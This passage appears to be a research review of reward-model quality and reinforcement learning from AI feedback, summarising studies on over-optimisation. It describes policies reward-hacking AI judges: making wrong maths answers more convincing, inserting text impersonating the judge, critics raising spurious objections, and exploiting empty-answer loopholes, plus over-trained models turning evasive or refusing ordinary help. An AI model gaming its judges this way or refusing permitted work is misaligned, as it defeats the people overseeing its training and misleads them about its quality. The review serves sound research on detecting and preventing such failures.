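PPO and similar methods raise an answer's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. A reward model that correctly ranks four answers but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 has perfect accuracy and hardly moves the policy. Another that scores the same answers 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 gets the best two in the wrong order but quickly steers the policy away from the worst.

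Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls a thousandfold, this minimum rises tenfold. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

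In one experiment, a public reward model, ArmoRM, supplied both the labels and the gold scores. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. Another was a copy of ArmoRM, altered to reduce the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. This copy was therefore perfectly accurate, yet it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the five trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

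| Study | Property of the reward model | Outcome it should predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human votes | Human ratings of DPO policies | r = 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 results on standard tasks | r = 0.87 |
| Kim, Kang and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench-style pairs | Proxy–gold divergence in best-of-n | r² = 0.03 |
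| Kim, Kang and colleagues | Accuracy on several varied solutions per problem | Proxy–gold divergence in best-of-n | r² = 0.94 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Gain in gold score after one pass | r = −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Gain in gold score after one pass | r = 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | Average of variance and accuracy | Gain in gold score after one pass | r = 0.94 |

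The negative correlation for accuracy largely reflects the compressed copy of ArmoRM, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but to make the policy learn slowly, so it does not mean that accuracy does harm. Among the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose almost exactly in line with variance (their reported figures give a correlation of 0.999), so either measure would have predicted much the same thing. Accuracy on answers from the existing dataset mostly fell as variance rose, from 76% for the reward model with the lowest variance to 63% for the one with the highest.

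High variance alone does not make a good reward model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gains in proxy score but not in gold score. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from how each method uses the reward model's scores. Best-of-n uses only the order of the answers, as did Frick and colleagues' version of DPO, in which the reward model only picked the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy tests don't measure. This would explain why Malik and colleagues' scores predicted best-of-n results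 well and PPO results poorly. It does not explain why Kim, Kang and colleagues could predict PPO results from rankings alone, though mathematics may be an easier case because every answer is either right or wrong.

Findings also differ on whose answers to use for testing. Frick and colleagues got good predictions from answers by many different models, as did Kim, Kang and colleagues, but Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' answers could be misleading. A cautious developer would test on both the policy's own answers and those of other models, since the policy's answers may change considerably during training.

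Razin and colleagues' correlations describe only the first pass through the prompts, when the gold score is still rising. With longer training, they saw gold scores level off and sometimes fall, and they expect this to be less of a problem with more accurate reward models. Variance mainly affects how fast the gold score rises, while accuracy has more influence on how high it can get before it falls.

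Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the finished policies. Kim, Kang and colleagues relied on answer keys. Razin and colleagues used the same model for labels and gold scores, so their setup leaves out labeller error.

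## Reinforcement learning on AI-generated comparisons, with people judging the result

When a policy learns from AI labels, labeller error shows up in the results only if someone other than the labeller judges the answers. A few research groups have trained policies this way and then asked people which answers they preferred. Anthropic ran the first large experiment of this kind, and its researchers noticed over-training but gave examples of it instead of measuring it.

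### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues trained their policy in two stages. They began with a model that was trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of the sixteen principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The fine-tuned model became the starting policy for the second stage, reinforcement learning, and also wrote both answers in every harmlessness comparison.

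In the second stage, a language model without any chat training compared the answers for harmlessness, and the human comparisons covered only helpfulness. People directly influenced what counted as harmless only by writing the principles and a few worked examples.

Crowdworkers judged the results by holding their own conversations and choosing between replies from two models at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. At any level of helpfulness, they found the policies trained with AI labels more harmless than those trained on human labels alone.

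The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. When Anthropic collected them, it asked workers which answer was more harmless, and they often chose evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply when both were harmless. The policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness was rated less harmless late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. If so, learning what the earlier workers had rewarded lowered its ratings from the later ones. Human labels can thus lead to over-optimisation even when the reward model fits them well.

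The policies trained with AI labels had a different problem. With too much training, they answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of these answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then told the user they were valued and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

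Either habit could have come from the labels. A labelling model asked to pick the answer that a polite and friendly person would give may well prefer the one with a kind closing sentence, and a model asked to pick the less harmful answer may prefer the sterner one. Alternatively, the reward model could have exaggerated a mild preference in the labels. It would help to have the labelling model compare over-trained answers with earlier ones. If it preferred the earlier answers, the reward model would be the source of the problem.

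### Softer labels

In response, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles so that the labeller would be less likely to prefer accusatory or exaggerated answers. They also spread the labels over all sixteen principles, so that no single wording determined every choice, and found that this made the reward model's scores more robust.

Bai and colleagues also adjusted how they used the labeller's confidence. Using its probabilities as labels worked much better than recording each choice as 100% or 0%. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers the labeller rated 70% likely to be better were better about 70% of the time.

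That calibration disappeared when they asked the labeller to reason step by step first. The written reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

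Confidence matters so much because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward lead for a label grows without limit as the label approaches 100%. A label of 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.41, 80% to 1.39 and 99% to 4.6, while 100% corresponds to no finite lead.

These leads also add up across comparisons. Suppose four possible replies to a rude question range from a calm objection to a furious denunciation, and the labeller prefers each reply to the next milder one. Suppose also that the starting policy gives the denunciation once for every 1,000 calm objections, and that β = 1. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, the best KL-penalised policy changes that ratio as follows:

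| Label for the harsher reply in each neighbouring pair | Total reward lead of the denunciation | Denunciations per 1,000 calm objections |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 64 |
| 99% | 13.8 | 970,000 |

The four replies are in the same order in every row. The rows differ only in the labeller's confidence, which determines whether the harshest reply stays rare or replaces all the others.

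Confident labels cause this when the reasoning turns the same slight preference into the same firm verdict nearly every time. If the reasoning instead favoured the harsher reply in 60% of similar pairs and the milder one in 40%, a reward model trained on many such pairs would still learn a lead of about 0.41.

Limiting the labels makes a clear case and a close call look almost the same. It also works much like a larger KL penalty on harmful prompts. Reducing a lead from 4.6 to 0.41 has the same effect on the best policy's choice between two answers as making β eleven times larger. The limit delays extreme answers but doesn't rule them out, because at a low β even a lead of 0.41 decides almost every choice.

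Bai and colleagues judged most of these adjustments by reading answers, and say the changes "qualitatively" seemed to improve quality and variety. They don't report crowdworker ratings with and without each adjustment, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### One general principle

Anthropic researchers later saw a decline that did show up in people's ratings. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage models from saying that they want power, survival, copies of themselves or an identity of their own, and from favouring risk. They wrote four principles for each of these five traits, and a 175-billion-parameter model used them to label pairs of answers. The reward model trained on these labels was much better at marking down such statements than reward models trained on human comparisons, which had never targeted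 them.

They then replaced the trait principles with nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. One version asked which answer would appeal to someone who "deeply loves humanity". A reward model trained on 97,706 of these comparisons did slightly worse on the five traits but surprisingly well on ordinary harmfulness. On 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful answer, it was more accurate than a same-sized reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

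Kundu and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts, for 500 steps each:

- One learned from the general-principle comparisons alone, with no human labels.
- Another learned from the same comparisons plus 97,706 human comparisons on helpfulness.
- The third learned from Constitutional AI's harmlessness labels, limited to 40–60%, plus the same human comparisons on helpfulness.

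Crowdworkers found the policy trained without human labels less and less helpful as training went on. After 250 steps they rated it as harmless as the Constitutional AI policy, but by step 500 its harmlessness rating had fallen too. It had become evasive, and the crowdworkers had instructions to mark evasive answers down. The policy trained with human helpfulness comparisons avoided this, ending up as helpful as the Constitutional AI policy and nearly as harmless.

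Kundu and colleagues also scored answers with a model trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, but these scores did not show the decline. By this measure, all three policies became less harmful throughout training, and the evasive one was the least harmful. A refusal to engage does no obvious harm, so a measure of harm alone cannot distinguish it from a good answer.

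Over-optimisation therefore occurred with a reward model that had matched people's judgements better than its human-trained counterpart in a test. The test covered only harmlessness, while half of the training prompts were ordinary requests for help. The reward model had not been trained on any comparisons about helpfulness, and Kundu and colleagues think this was the main cause of the evasiveness.

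Adding the missing comparisons changed both who supplied the labels and what the labels were about, so it does not follow that those comparisons had to come from people. A third group, of AI-generated comparisons on helpfulness, would have separated the effects of these two changes.

### Equal win rates for human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly, by using each to train the same kind of policy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained the policies and reward models from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used the largest version to generate the AI labels. People then ranked answers from the different policies without knowing which policy had produced each one.

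Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, and both kinds of training made answers longer. The summaries grew from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated each win rate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | At equal length | Helpful dialogue | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
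| Human labels against the starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Much of the apparent gain in summarising came from longer summaries, but this was similar for AI and human labels. In the harmless dialogue task, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. Training on both sets of summary labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

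The policies did equally well even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. For summaries, they predicted the human choice on 74.2% of pairs, compared with 79.3% for reward models trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. The extra errors may do little harm, or training may have stopped before the policies had exploited them.

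Lee and colleagues also tested direct-RLAIF, which uses a judge's ratings as the reward instead of training a reward model. The judge was the same size as the policy. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small model labelled pairs to train a reward model. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. This is consistent with the idea that removing the reward model removes its fitting error, but the judge also rated single answers instead of comparing pairs, which could explain some of the difference.

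To choose the policy that people would judge from each training run, Lee and colleagues took four saved versions with high rewards, had a language model compare them with the starting policy, read roughly a dozen examples and picked the best. They also removed the stray full stops and spaces that the policies had begun adding to the ends of summaries, possibly as a form of reward hacking. Both steps make sense for a developer who wants a good model, but they make the judged policies untypical of their training runs and hide the later part of the curve, where over-optimisation would appear.

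Equal win rates at one chosen version are weak evidence of how two runs will compare later in training. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − γ ln d), two runs can have the same gold score and then diverge. As an invented example, one run has α = 1 and γ = 0.3, and the other has α = 1.14 and γ = 0.4. At a KL divergence of 16 nats, both have a gold score of 2.34, so a comparison there would show no difference between the labels behind the two runs. The first run's score keeps rising until about 106 nats, while the second's peaks at about 40. At 100 nats, the first run scores 3.09 and the second 2.19.

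The summaries showed a small hint of such a difference. Several from the policy trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the original posts. The phrase resembles the stock reassurance in Constitutional AI. But when people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, they found no significant difference between the two policies.

### Simulated annotators, with and without noise

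Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, did follow policies past their peak, with both human and AI labels. They wanted to simulate human feedback cheaply so that researchers could try out training methods. For the simulation to be useful, a method that over-optimises on human labels should also do so on simulated ones.

Dubois and colleagues built thirteen simulated annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, using different prompts and examples. One was told to prefer long answers and another short ones. Each label came from one of these annotators, and the researchers then replaced half of the labels with random choices, which reverses a quarter of all labels on average. For comparison, they collected labels from a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise, and from crowdworkers.

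The pool and the crowdworkers agreed with a human majority about equally often (65% and 66% of the time) but differed in consistency. The table shows, for each source, how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others, and what happened when Dubois and colleagues optimised against a reward model trained on that source's labels.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with its own majority | Who judged the policies | Result of further optimisation |
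|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Crowdworkers | Win rate rose, then fell |
| Thirteen annotators with reversed labels | 43% | The same annotators, without reversals | Win rate rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | The same GPT-4 prompt | Win rate kept rising |

The top row shows that over-optimisation also occurs when real people supply both the labels and the verdicts. PPO typically did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. Ever-longer answers did not cause the later decline, since with human labels the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683 by step 40, then shrank to 496 by step 200.

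Random label reversals accounted for most of the over-optimisation in the simulation. With best-of-n, there was no decline using the thirteen annotators without reversals, but there apparently was one using the single GPT-4 prompt with reversals. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and 25% was the lowest rate at which they saw over-optimisation.

This kind of noise increases fitting error. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the average difference between the votes for two answers, so a reward model needs about four times as many labels to estimate that difference equally well. The 10,000 comparisons in each dataset were therefore about as informative as 2,500 without reversals. That is not far above the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than guessing. If this explanation is right, more labels should delay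 the decline.

The result for GPT-4 does not establish that consistent AI labels prevent over-optimisation, because GPT-4 was judging policies trained on its own labels, which hides its labeller error. Dubois and colleagues had people judge only one PPO policy trained on those labels, saved at step 30. The table compares this policy with others by the share of 805 instructions on which people preferred each one's answer to an OpenAI model's.

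| Policy | Source of labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | None | 44% |
| PPO | Thirteen annotators with reversed labels | 43% |

Consistent AI labels helped about half as much as human labels. The last row is more worrying, because PPO on the noisy labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to the simulated annotators, but people saw no improvement in the best policy from that training. Sampling error is under two percentage points for each figure, too small to explain the difference. The reversed labels can't fully explain it either, because the policy clearly improved by the simulated annotators' standard despite them. Much of what it learned raised its win rate with the simulated annotators but not with the people they were meant to simulate.

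Dubois and colleagues distinguish simulating people from replacing them. The noisy annotators ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did, so they are useful for choosing a method. For a developer who wants to release a policy trained on AI labels, the consistent labeller is the better choice.

### Whether the gain comes from the comparisons

Even when people confirm a gain, a simpler method might have produced it. A model good enough to compare answers can usually write them too, and a developer could train the policy to imitate those answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that many RLAIF projects had fine-tuned their starting policy on answers from GPT-3.5 and then taken comparisons from the stronger GPT-4. Some of the improvement might therefore come from bringing in a stronger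 model.

The experiments used several families of open models. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO on GPT-4's comparisons typically raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any comparisons, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude.

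Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers lie around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Comparisons between the student's own answers include very few good ones, so the student cannot learn much about the best region from them, whereas imitating the teacher moves it there directly. In theory, lowering β would move the student further, but in practice it would also let the student exploit errors in the reward model. A developer who starts with a weak policy is therefore more tempted to over-optimise, because the policy has to move a long way to reach good answers.

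The model that supplied the comparisons also judged these policies, using the same prompt and with no human judges. This should have favoured the policies trained on its comparisons. But Li and colleagues' work on preference leakage found that judges favour models trained on their answers much more than models trained on their choices. Imitation may therefore have succeeded partly because GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own.

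Lee and colleagues' results also limit the argument's reach. In their test of direct-RLAIF on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so there was no stronger teacher to imitate. People still preferred the trained policy's answers 66% of the time. Their main experiments are more open to the argument, because the labeller was much larger than the policy and they did not compare RLAIF with imitating the labeller's answers.

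### Human ratings since 2024

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have used people to judge policies trained on AI-generated comparisons. The main evidence still comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, which are far weaker than current ones as policies and as labellers.

The shortage extends beyond language models. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work on reinforcement learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with anyone but themselves. Researchers usually use simulated people instead, who can be poor substitutes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a language model imitating individual buyers predicted their choices correctly 61.6% of the time, and concludes that this accuracy is too low for the model to replace human evaluation.

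Cost explains only part of this. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for people to judge one model on all 805 instructions. At that price, judging ten saved versions from each of five training runs would cost about $12,000, which many laboratories could afford. Researchers would also need to check that the ratings were reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no figures for agreement between annotators. Lee and colleagues did report agreement, which was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that all raters gave the same ranking.

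## Reinforcement learning against AI judges where the right answer is known

Researchers can measure an AI labeller's errors without human ratings by choosing tasks with known answers. For example, the policy solves mathematics problems, and an AI judge without the answer key decides which solutions to reward. The researchers use the key only to check the policy's final answers, which they can do as often as they like.

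The judge's verdict is itself the reward in this design, so the only error left is labeller error, whereas Gao and colleagues' design left only fitting error. Correctness is measured against an answer key instead of people's judgements, which is reasonable in school mathematics because nearly everyone would accept the key.

Two rates describe such a judge: the share of right answers it accepts, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, called the false-positive rate. If a fraction A of the policy's answers are right, then

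share of all answers accepted = A × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − A) × (false-positive rate).

A policy can raise the share of its answers that a judge accepts by getting more of them right or by making its wrong answers more acceptable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case of the second. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, without writing out its reasoning, which limited its accuracy to 21%. Acting as its own judge, the model accepted 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, which works out to 72% of all its answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted to answers it had rejected. Afterwards it accepted 94% of its answers, but only 20% were right.

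In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but chose the preferred answers with the answer key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. Under the formula, acceptance can exceed accuracy (A) by at most 1 − A, so the gap has less room to grow when accuracy is high. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they started with 76–88% of answers right, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points.

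The wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families. A panel of three judges that all had to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Seeing a plausible solution first had apparently led the judge to agree with it, and the judges' inability to do the mathematics was not the main cause of their errors.

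### A judge weaker than the policy

Developers are likely to use existing models to judge newer, more capable ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind with much larger models than Zhou's. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

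Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the answer key. Well before halfway through training, about 90% of solutions contained remarks written as though by the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the reward came from the answer key instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%, so the policy could learn more than it did with the judge's rewards.

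Training on the answer key also produced a much larger gap between rewards on training problems and on held-out ones than training on the judge did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that works on a judge tends to work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few problems where it earns reward and then use it everywhere.

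### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, following a 2018 proposal called debate. The same model wrote a solution as the generator and argued against it as the critic. The judge read both texts before voting. If the generator received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, and training updated the model in both roles. After training, users see only the generator's first answer.

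With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. The improvement over the judge alone, as a share of the improvement from using the key, was

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%.

More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. A developer without an answer key can't tell where the peak is, so this stability is more useful to them than the two extra points.

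The statistical evidence for those two points is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, and had only one run with the key.

Some of the delay in reward hacking may also come from gentler training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Gentler training would not by itself explain why, late in training, the generator facing a critic still took mathematical shortcuts but did not show the impersonation seen in the other runs.

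Debate also needed a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. This prevents the critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but it also prevents a full explanation of a subtle error.

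Instructions to be honest made little difference. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, it soon learned during training to solve the problems anyway.

Kenton and colleagues found that letting the generator reply to the critic helped when the judge was weakened, but not with the normal judge. They weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made the policy exploit it sooner. Adding the generator's reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level achieved with one critique and the normal judge. The arguments were often poor, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the generator replying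 with capital letters and accusations.

### When critics help and when they mislead

Wells and colleagues (2026), in concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a less favourable result with a similar design. A weaker model judged the policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already solve most of its problems. The critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted, so debate made reward hacking worse, although the generator's accuracy still rose.

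A judge that is often wrong can still improve a policy, because training depends on which answers receive more reward. As an invented example, suppose a critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most right answers, but a right answer still receives three times as much reward as a wrong one on average. A judge that accepts 99% of both makes fewer mistakes when the policy is usually right, but its rewards don't favour right answers. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both players to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts became less reliable than in an ordinary debate, but the generator reached about the same peak accuracy.

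Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues' policy had little left to learn, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. But the critic also came to dominate the debate in Kenton and colleagues' own runs without word limits, which suggests that the rules of the debate matter at least as much as the tasks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without any training, whether a critic improved weaker judges' verdicts on programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by making the judges accept fewer wrong answers. It was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in those three pairings but not in the other two, where the judges checked the solutions less often once they had a critic's opinion to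 rely on. Five pairings can only suggest that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong, but this rule fits Kenton and colleagues' experiment. A separate test there showed that the policy could learn to classify solutions accurately, although teaching it to convince the judge of the truth was much slower.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n in place of reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing both the solutions and the critiques. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones brought no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs in which a critic that did not learn was no better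 than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because only a policy trained for a long time can learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main results come from only 28 questions.

### Judge quality or the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If reward hacking depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve, but a good judge could remain useful for longer if its own quality matters more.

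In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations with 12 pairings of small policies and judges on GSM8K. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang trained the policies with GRPO, usually for 150 to 200 steps, and repeated each pairing two to four times.

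Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1. For the false-positive rates in the table, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
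|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 47% |

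Wang defined the depth of hacking as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC, so judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, which is too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. A judge's size alone predicted depth poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

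No pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than four points at any stage. To test whether the judges limited the gains, Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one improved by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. So there is good evidence only for the larger policy that the judge's reward prevented an improvement the same training could have produced.

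These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy picks the most likely next token at every step. When the policy sampled answers at random, as it did during training, accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings and then fell, much like the gold scores in other experiments. In one case, sampled accuracy rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while greedy accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy give the answers it already favoured more consistently. Using true answers as the reward had the same early effect, so a rise in sampled accuracy did not show that the policy had learned new mathematics.

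Wang's main evidence on the capability gap is a comparison chosen before the runs. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap determined how quickly hacking developed, hacking should have taken at least as long in the first pairing. Instead, it reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pairing, compared with 90 in the second. A second comparison also suggested that the gap does not determine the speed of hacking.

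That does not refute Kenton and colleagues, who are concerned with judges weaker than the policy. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it could solve almost as many of the problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). However, Kenton and colleagues' evidence cannot separate the two explanations. They handicapped the judge while keeping the same policy, which both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between judge and policy, so both explanations predict faster hacking.

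The clearest test is to keep the judge and change the policy, but the results conflict. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, Wang's larger policy reached a depth of 0.5 in about half as many steps as the smaller one, but the two took about the same time to reach 0.3. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was slower to reach 0.3. Raychev and colleagues had found that a larger policy peaked sooner against the same judge in creative writing. Wang concludes that 12 pairings cannot separate the two explanations statistically. In both experiments, a better judge slowed hacking or made it shallower.

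### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge usually has several flaws, and a policy can exploit only those it encounters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw will be exploited first from two rates measured before training: how often the policy produces a given pattern of empty answer, and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product of these rates the pattern's exposure. If 4% of a policy's answers follow a pattern and the judge accepts half of them, a training step with 256 answers will reward about five empty answers.

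Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. Unlike the other judges in this section, theirs saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The judges still accepted some answers that contained no mathematics, and the study covered 14 known patterns of this kind.

The policy by itself produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and control runs with an unaltered policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples of the patterns, varying how common each one was. Exploitation followed in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only 6. In six further runs, they planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components gave different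 predictions of which would be exploited first. The pattern with the higher exposure was first in all six.

In the main runs, exploitation began after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. Exposure does not predict what happens later, because the policy can switch to a pattern that the judge accepts more often if it still produces that pattern occasionally.

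Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage (its weight in the update) of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

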